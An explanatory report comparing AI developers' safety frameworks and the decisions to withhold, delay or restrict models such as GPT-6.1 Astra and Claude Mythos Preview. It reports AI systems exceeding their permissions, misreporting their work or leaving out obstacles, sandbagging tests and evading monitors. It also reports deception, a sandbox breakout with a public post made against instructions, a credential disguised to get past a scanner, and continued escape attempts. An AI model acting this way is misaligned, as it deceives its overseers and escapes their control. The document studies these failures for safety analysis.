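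One argument for Anthropic's change is that a company does better to openly withdraw a promise it expects to break under pressure. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to interpret test results generously, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced it to stop. The new policy removes some of that pressure, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

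Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs. A model counts as "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated research, so neither commitment covers a less advanced model that could help make weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

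Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make the decision. Every three to six months, they approve a Risk Report in which Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The trust has a stronger role in such cases than OpenAI's advisory group because the trust can withhold its approval.

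Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to assess the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind first published its safety framework in May 2024. The newest version listed on its website in July 2026 was version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. The framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. To set them, the company works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then identifies the minimum abilities each would require.

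Google DeepMind uses "critical" for its dangerous thresholds generally, while at OpenAI the word refers to the upper of two levels, which brings special rules for development. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered models that gave people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. That is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level.

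Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also had thresholds for harmful manipulation. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its own framework in 2025. That framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also believes that many persuasion risks need systemic or societal solutions. A model unusually good at manipulating people could therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI.

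The April 2026 update to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combined the rules on misalignment with those on automated AI research and added a section on governance. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall, partly because of a stricter security standard, but finds the governance section thin. The company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability. The same is largely true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their frameworks at least make clear who makes the final decision.

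### Models that only staff use

OpenAI's framework covers some models used only by staff, but the triggers differ by area. A High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define. A High rating in biology requires better security during development, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. The framework also covers any internal agent that represents a substantial increase in capability.

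Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has adopted internal rules that are stricter and more specific than its published framework. Before the incident, it monitored internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not every run with tools. In August 2026, it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered any use with tools.

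The new system starts with detectors that need little computing power and examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

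OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages separated by safety reviews. Models begin in sealed-off research environments, then go to staff for practical work, and finally to customers. OpenAI now believes that models should have no live internet access during frontier training. The review before internal use corresponds roughly to Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, but neither company includes its procedure in its main published framework.

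Anthropic's policy regulates internal use mainly by requiring reports. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, but the policy sets no fixed test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

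People have already disputed whether the reporting rule required Anthropic to include Mythos Preview in its first Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic gave staff access to the model on 24 February, the day the rewritten policy took effect. One reason to include it is that the model was a large advance and could act inside the company with little human approval of each step. But under the current wording, the duty depends on what Anthropic has determined by the time it publishes, and the company later admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed. On that reading, a developer can leave a model out because it has not finished assessing it, even though an unassessed model may be the one readers most need to know about.

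In July, Anthropic loosened its timing rules so that a Risk Report has to cover only the models in use on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Under that rule, a report published in late February could have omitted Mythos because of the date alone. The next report would have to review the decision to deploy it, but by then staff might have been using the model for months.

Anthropic's most recent internal rule delays the use of new models for capabilities research, which is work on making models more capable. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for this research. Safety research is exempt. The wait is an experiment, and it gives Anthropic some time to study a model before using it to help build its successor.

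The main objection is that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps to the wait. The exemption makes this harder, because much research, such as work on better methods for training models to follow instructions, could make models both safer and more useful. An exempt project could also give the model access to code, computers and credentials, so the wait does not prevent every kind of accident. Some of the Mythos Preview incidents appeared only after weeks of varied internal use, and 14 days of mostly safety work might not reveal similar problems. An outside auditor with access to usage records could at least check which projects had used the model and when.

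### Where the wording leaves room

#### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The formal designation came more than three weeks later. Acting early was sensible because waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

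The framework does not define "cannot rule out" as a trigger. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and calls for extra safeguards for models it forecasts will become Critical. Neither phrase specifies what staff should do if they think the chance is 10%. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any advanced model, since no set of tests can exclude every hidden ability. In practice, someone decides how much doubt is enough, and OpenAI has not published a probability or a minimum amount of testing.

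#### "Adequate" safeguards

OpenAI's rules require it to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's greater attention to misalignment during internal use, but objected that the text generally doesn't state a level of assurance for the safeguards and concluded that it was not much of a commitment.

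OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from the framework whether 91.5% is sufficient. OpenAI's staff are supposed to set a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figures. A single minimum refusal rate would be too simple, because filters and monitoring may stop many of the requests that Astra does not refuse.

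Some developers have more precise rules. METR reports that xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, rely much more on numerical test scores than most others do. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgment, but a fixed test may become too easy or fail to cover a new danger. Anthropic dropped pre-specified tests in 2024 for this reason. In 2026 it also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. It admits that developers may now disagree widely about what counts as a good argument for safety. It would prefer outside bodies to judge these arguments, but they do not yet have that authority over Anthropic's releases.

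#### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

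Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions under less demanding conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If a competitor released a model with similar hacking skills and weak filters, the group could conclude that OpenAI's model adds little further risk and recommend release. The framework does not make clear when such a conclusion would count as a formal relaxation that OpenAI must announce.

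Under Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, evidence about competitors can commit the company to a delay. To tell whether a clause applies, Anthropic would need to know what rivals are developing and how well they protect it, but rivals keep much of this secret. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information it needs. When the evidence is unclear, the commitments to delay do not take effect, and the company has to use its judgment.

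### What the rules require for a failed version's weights

Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains specific rules for the weights of a failed version, including whether staff should delete them, how long staff may keep them, and who may run them again. Both companies have general security requirements that reduce the risk of theft, and OpenAI strengthened encryption and other protections for the weights of its most capable models when it began to suspect that Astra was Critical.

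The frameworks mostly treat failure as temporary. If OpenAI's advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends stronger ones or a different form of release. Anthropic commits to delay under certain conditions. This approach works when a model needs a better filter, but it works less well when a bad tendency remains after retraining, because the company may then have several unsafe checkpoints that it never intends to release.

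The rules for derived models are also incomplete. Under OpenAI's framework, models that the company distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one that did not cross the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. The framework has no equivalent provision for models made from a version that failed. A smaller model trained on a failed version's outputs might fall below every capability threshold but still have learned to ignore access restrictions, and a test of its abilities alone would not reveal this.

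## Models withheld, delayed or released with restrictions

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the flagship model it had launched less than four weeks earlier. The company had planned to put the update into ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Asianet Newsable's summary of the Wall Street Journal story.

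In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users about the work it had done. The model took actions and used outside tools without asking for permission, and it misreported what it had and had not done more often than earlier versions. The two faults are worse together, because a user who receives a false report does not know that there is anything to undo.

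The model was better than its predecessors in other ways. It was less prone to what Jain calls laziness, which is giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, and the agent can't open one of the spreadsheets. A lazy agent would stop, while a persistent one would look for another copy. This is helpful if it finds one in a shared folder, but a violation if it uses a colleague's login to get one. Training that rewards finished reports will encourage both ways of getting the copy, unless the scoring penalises using the colleague's login.

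OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's test scores or the scores it needed to pass, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short. Dangerous capabilities alone would probably not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already released the original Astra at the Critical level.

#### What happened to the weights

OpenAI cancelled the release but plans to build future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, according to Transformer journalist Jasper Jackson in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). A base model is normally the product of pretraining. OpenAI also plans to study the root causes of the faults, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's story. A new reinforcement learning run from the base model could avoid faults that arose in that stage,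 but every later version might inherit faults that came from pretraining.

OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the finished 6.1 checkpoint internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain said that development inside the company should be safe too, but described the bar for models that OpenAI ships to users as "extremely high", which suggests a lower bar for internal use. Yet most of the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents happened during its own testing, and few if any came from customers. If staff still run 6.1 with access to tools, cancelling the release has removed only part of the risk.

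News reports described the model as scrapped or cancelled. In November, OpenAI gave it as an example of "holding back" a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds more like a postponement.

The decision was separate from a training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. In that case, a different model had exploited a flaw in the network settings during a test and got answers from an outside chatbot, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

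#### How GPT-6.2 Astra compares

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it dropped 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes 6.2 as a model for complex professional work, such as building financial models. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether 6.2 descends from 6.1. Because OpenAI planned to reuse the base, the two models probably share an ancestor, but 6.2 could still contain none of 6.1's later training.

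The new model did not clearly fix both of the faults that stopped 6.1. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that 6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart, 6.2 Sol, did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". The problem resembles the false reporting that helped to stop 6.1, but without 6.1's scores nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new model misreports more or less than 6.1 did.

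Similar test scores may also hide a decline. OpenAI found that 6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the original Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks a company whose scores stay level is falling behind. His argument is stronger for tests that a model can recognise than for replays of real work, which seem to make models less suspicious.

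### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the original Astra on 3 September after delaying parts of its development. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to publicly slow a model specifically because of hacking risks. That depends on what counts as slowing, since Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April largely for the same reason.

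#### The evidence for the Critical level

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call the model Critical. Some of it came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

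To reach the Critical level, a model must find new flaws, not just exploit known ones. During the V8 test, Astra found two that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Security experts then tested it on a browser and an operating system with strong protections. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

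These results show that Astra could attack well-protected software. They are less conclusive about whether it met the framework's requirement that a model can do so in "many" critical systems without human intervention, since the published examples involve browsers and an operating system, and experts led the second group of tests. OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. Overestimating Astra's abilities would have led OpenAI to add some unnecessary safeguards, while underestimating them could have given attackers a very powerful tool.

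OpenAI ran Astra for these results with the permissions it gives to approved security specialists. An ordinary customer would meet more refusals.

#### The safeguards for release

OpenAI judged on the same day that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It relied partly on the improved refusals described earlier and partly on limited access to prevent misuse. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and gave the monitors of those accounts more context, which makes them more likely to detect an attacker who splits a plan into several harmless-looking requests.

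The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked to. OpenAI added automatic monitoring that runs whenever the released model uses tools. *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring takes significant computing power. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through the API ends.

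These safeguards also affect legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the system might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a hospital waiting for approval may be left with a flaw that Astra could have found.

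OpenAI released Astra even though it could sometimes evade monitors and could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. The company argued that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. The decision therefore depended heavily on Astra's good results in alignment tests.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got access first, and that most paying customers and API developers were to follow within days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that users of the free service and the cheapest paid plan got no access.

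#### What testers found after the release

On 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed its decision on 6.1, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of the simulated hacking exercises described earlier. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Astra launched attacks on its own initiative significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects.

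Astra showed signs of recognising the simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, was still concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked some targets it had described as real. OpenAI did not withdraw Astra. The next day, the company's announcement of a cheaper model, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, still offered GPT-6 Astra as "our most intelligent model".

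### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, mainly organisations that maintain important software. The terms of use allowed only cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In its safety report, Anthropic explains that it wanted defenders to benefit first, because the same skills would help attackers if anyone could use the model.

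Anthropic's decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the report. Hacking skill alone does not trigger any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low in the areas the policy covers. It expected the risk from new biological or chemical weapons to stay low even with a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

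Anthropic therefore set a stricter limit than its written rules required. That reflects well on its judgment, but it also means the company could have given everyone access without breaking its policy. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has thresholds for cybersecurity, so OpenAI could not sell Astra until it judged the safeguards sufficient.

Bad behaviour was not the main reason for the restriction either. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially all of its measures, although the model's skill made its rare failures more dangerous.

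Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, Claude Fable 5, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the public sibling of Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic does not seem to have said whether they have the same weights as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 may therefore be a filtered version of a successor to Mythos Preview.

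On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

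### Anthropic's pause on general release

In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue without slowing down. A few days later, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the 30 November announcement that introduced the 14-day wait before capabilities research, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

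Anthropic decided in advance that its current filters were not good enough for whatever it would build next, so the pause does not depend on any one model's test result. A developer that waits for a model to fail a test has to decide whether to withhold it once it is ready to sell, when customers may already be expecting it. With an advance pause, someone at Anthropic has to make the case for restarting releases. But Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters have improved enough, so the pause could last a few weeks or much longer.

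The restriction covers general release, so Anthropic could apparently still offer a new model to vetted partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

### Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour

At first sight, developers responded to dangerous abilities by restricting access, and to bad behaviour by cancelling the release.

| Model | Main finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Great skill at hacking | Selected partners only, from 7 April |
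| GPT-6 Astra | Critical level in cybersecurity | Delay, then release from 3 September with limits on cyber functions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded permissions and misreported its work | No release |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Safer than its predecessor, but often tried to get around warnings | Release on 29 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but left out obstacles more often | Release on 17 November |
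| Anthropic's next frontier models | Filters against misuse not good enough | General release paused on 30 November |

Developers have good reason to treat misuse by criminals differently from a model that ignores permissions. They can greatly reduce the risk of misuse by choosing who gets access, because a bank's security team is unlikely to use Astra to attack a hospital. But a model that ignores permissions may do so for the bank's team as readily as for anyone else, so checking customers' identities does little to reduce that risk.

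Several of OpenAI's releases do not fit this pattern. One day after it dropped 6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with nearly the same abilities as the original Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports these results:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a stress test of safety when using a computer | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
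| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

A model that behaves badly may still be released and stay on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol even though it tried to get around warnings in almost a quarter of cases. It did better in other tests. OpenAI observed no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. GPT-6.2 Astra later went on sale despite its less complete reports, and the original Astra stayed on sale after the AI Security Institute published its findings.

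OpenAI's decisions may depend more on how a new version compares with the one it would replace. GPT-6.1 Sol was much safer than GPT-6 Sol, while 6.1 Astra was worse than the original Astra at staying within its permissions and at honest reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra is a borderline case because it was about as good as the original in most tests and worse in at least one kind of reporting. If OpenAI decides this way, a model with a less safe predecessor has an easier test to pass. Customers who switch from GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol get a safer model, but those who switch from the original Astra to 6.1 Sol to save money may not. However, the bar Jain mentioned could equally be a fixed minimum that 6.1 Sol met and 6.1 Astra did not.

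The model's commercial value is another possible explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model less than a month old, and OpenAI could keep selling the older one. Mythos Preview and the original Astra were much larger advances, so their developers had more to gain from finding a safe way to sell them. If 6.1 Astra had been as large an advance, OpenAI might have tried harder to release it with restrictions, for example by blocking its access to outside tools.

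The capability cases also fit the pattern less well than they first appear to. Restricting Mythos Preview to Anthropic's chosen partners had the same effect on nearly everyone else as cancelling its release, and the November pause will have that effect while it lasts. The clearest difference is that no customers received 6.1 Astra. These few decisions come from only two companies, and developers presumably drop many versions without announcing it, so the public cases may not be typical.

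### Whether delays are costly or good publicity

Some people suspect that companies hold back models to make their technology seem more powerful. OpenAI has warned about a model's dangers before, in 2019, when it initially declined to release an early GPT model that it considered too dangerous. Jackson expected similar accusations over 6.1 Astra, and accepts that AI executives' dramatic warnings have helped convince people that their products are incredibly powerful.

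This suspicion is more plausible for Mythos Preview and the original Astra than for 6.1. When a company reports that its model can break into well-protected computers, it warns the public but also advertises the model to security departments. Few customers would be impressed to hear that an office assistant acts without permission and gives false accounts of its work. If OpenAI had wanted publicity for 6.1, it could have talked about the model's persistence and said nothing about its honesty.

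The timing was also bad for OpenAI. The news came a day before DevDay, its annual developer conference, and the same day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5. Jackson reports that some users promised on social media to switch to Anthropic's models, though this is weak evidence of lost sales. He also sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about the safety of AI models. OpenAI limited the damage by launching GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fifth of the original Astra's price.

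Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety concerns. Postponing a listing can be expensive for a company and its staff, but OpenAI still had interested investors and was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Legal risk may also have influenced the decision on 6.1. Florida was already suing OpenAI and wanted a court to forbid new models without additional safeguards, and the company had just apologised for its agents' unauthorised access to Australian government websites. If OpenAI had released 6.1 and the model had exceeded its permissions on a customer's network, the company's own tests showing this behaviour would have been damaging evidence in court. OpenAI therefore had a selfish reason to hold the model back, even if it would gain no publicity from doing so.

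Withholding 6.1 probably had a real but moderate cost for OpenAI, which still had a flagship to sell and released a replacement within two months. The decision is therefore limited evidence of what the company would do if it had no adequate older model and a competitor was ahead. Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because private companies have strong financial reasons to release them.

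## Repairing a failed version and testing it again

A developer that decides not to release a version usually still wants a product from the same work. It can discard the version and return to an earlier checkpoint, train the version further, or leave the weights unchanged and add safeguards around them. In each case it has to test again, and the second test result is harder to interpret because the developer now knows which test it has to pass.

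### Discarding, retraining or adding safeguards

Suppose a company finds that its new coding agent uses passwords it comes across in other people's files. The company can return to a checkpoint from before this behavior appeared, but it loses anything useful the model learned afterwards. It also has to change something in the training that followed, or the behavior will probably come back. Going back only as far as the base model, as OpenAI planned to do after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, at least avoids repeating pretraining.

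The company could instead continue training the failed version on tasks in which the agent finds a password and has to ask before using it. Anthropic describes this kind of repair as a slow loop in which researchers propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in unfamiliar situations without making the model less capable. Testing in unfamiliar situations matters because the agent may learn to ask about passwords only in tasks that resemble the new training.

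Further training can also disturb behaviour that was fine before. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass every standard test of its outward behaviour and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless update. The paper proves that such models can exist but doesn't show that they are common. Still, a developer that reruns only the test the old version failed has no current evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

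Adding safeguards is usually quicker than retraining. The company could block the agent's access to files that contain passwords, or add a monitor that pauses the agent when it uses a password. Neither safeguard changes the model's weights, so the habit may reappear, for example in a new internal tool that nobody has connected to the monitor. Developers therefore often combine safeguards with further training.

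### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

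Anthropic had made similar observations. Early snapshots were far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, even extreme ones. In one set of tests, they almost always complied when asked to run apps that would deceive and harm their users. Anthropic believed this obedience explained most, but not all, of Apollo's results. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and none used the sort of prompt a typical assistant would have.

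While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored the dataset but did not consider the omission the only cause, and the repair also required several other changes to its training methods. Afterwards, the model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts. When it did, someone had generally also written the beginning of its replies.

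Anthropic released the final version without results from Apollo's tests of it. It relied on its own automated audit, which included similar scenarios, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like its other released models. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a commentary on the safety report, criticises this choice because an obvious fault can hide subtler ones. For example, if a snapshot obeys nearly any system prompt, testers may attribute deception to obedience when the deception has another cause. A second outside assessment after the repair would therefore have been nearly as useful as the first, although the commentary agrees that the release was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

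Apollo eventually tested the released version and published the comparison a month later in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). In tests that gave the model no goal, or a goal without stressing it, the released version schemed (covertly worked against the people in charge) about half as often as the early snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the instructions stressed that nothing but the goal mattered, results improved on four tests and worsened on three, and the overall rate of scheming did not change significantly.

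These results don't fit Anthropic's explanation very well. If excessive obedience had caused most of the deception, the repair should have helped most where the instructions were most forceful. One possible reason is that the forceful instructions were not openly harmful, so training on harmful system prompts may not have changed how the model responded to them. Apollo also cautions that its tests with forceful instructions measure a mixture of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do.

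Apollo had made its recommendation without knowing how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what protections the company planned, and it was no longer sure whether the advice was appropriate or too cautious. It would now recommend finding the origin of the behaviour and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic had done much of this before the release, but it had found only part of the cause.

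One known fault remained largely unrepaired. If the model believed it had already begun an unauthorised escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally carried on. Ordinary training had not penalised this much, and Anthropic added targeted training only very late. Anthropic released the model anyway because it considered its security strong enough to stop a model of that ability, and because the model rarely started escape attempts. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 as low and expressed moderate confidence that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals.

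### OpenAI's long-running model

In the Opus 4 case, testers found the fault before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second case, which began with incidents in real work. OpenAI had built an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored it.

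Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in an internal channel. In another, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential to get it through. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour. Its controls mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve.

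OpenAI paused internal access, but this could not undo the model's earlier public post. Although OpenAI quickly took the post down, other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite it.

OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had observed and retrained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. Part of the problem was that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When OpenAI trained the model to remember them, it stayed within its limits for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The user then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

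OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is limited evidence. OpenAI does not disclose how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the monitor caught. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its outputs vary and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. The missed actions were "low severity" partly by luck. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

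Replaying past failures tests the repair only against faults the developer already knows about. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests did lead to safer behaviour in use, but the old tests had also seemed adequate until the model did something they did not cover. Continuing to limit and monitor access after the repair was therefore at least as important as the replay.

### What a pass proves

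Suppose that 10% of a developer's candidates are unsafe. Its test catches 80% of the unsafe ones and passes 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe candidates, 855 pass. The chance that a passing candidate is unsafe is therefore

20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%

This figure does not depend on how many candidates the developer has already discarded, provided that each new candidate has a 10% chance of being unsafe regardless of what happened to earlier ones.

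Now suppose that the developer trains its models against the test, and they learn to pass it without becoming safer. If the catch rate drops to 20%, 80 of the 100 unsafe candidates pass, and the chance becomes

80 / (80 + 855) = 8.6%

A passing candidate is now nearly four times as likely to be unsafe. But the pass rate has risen from 87.5% to 93.5%, so the developer's records show an improvement.

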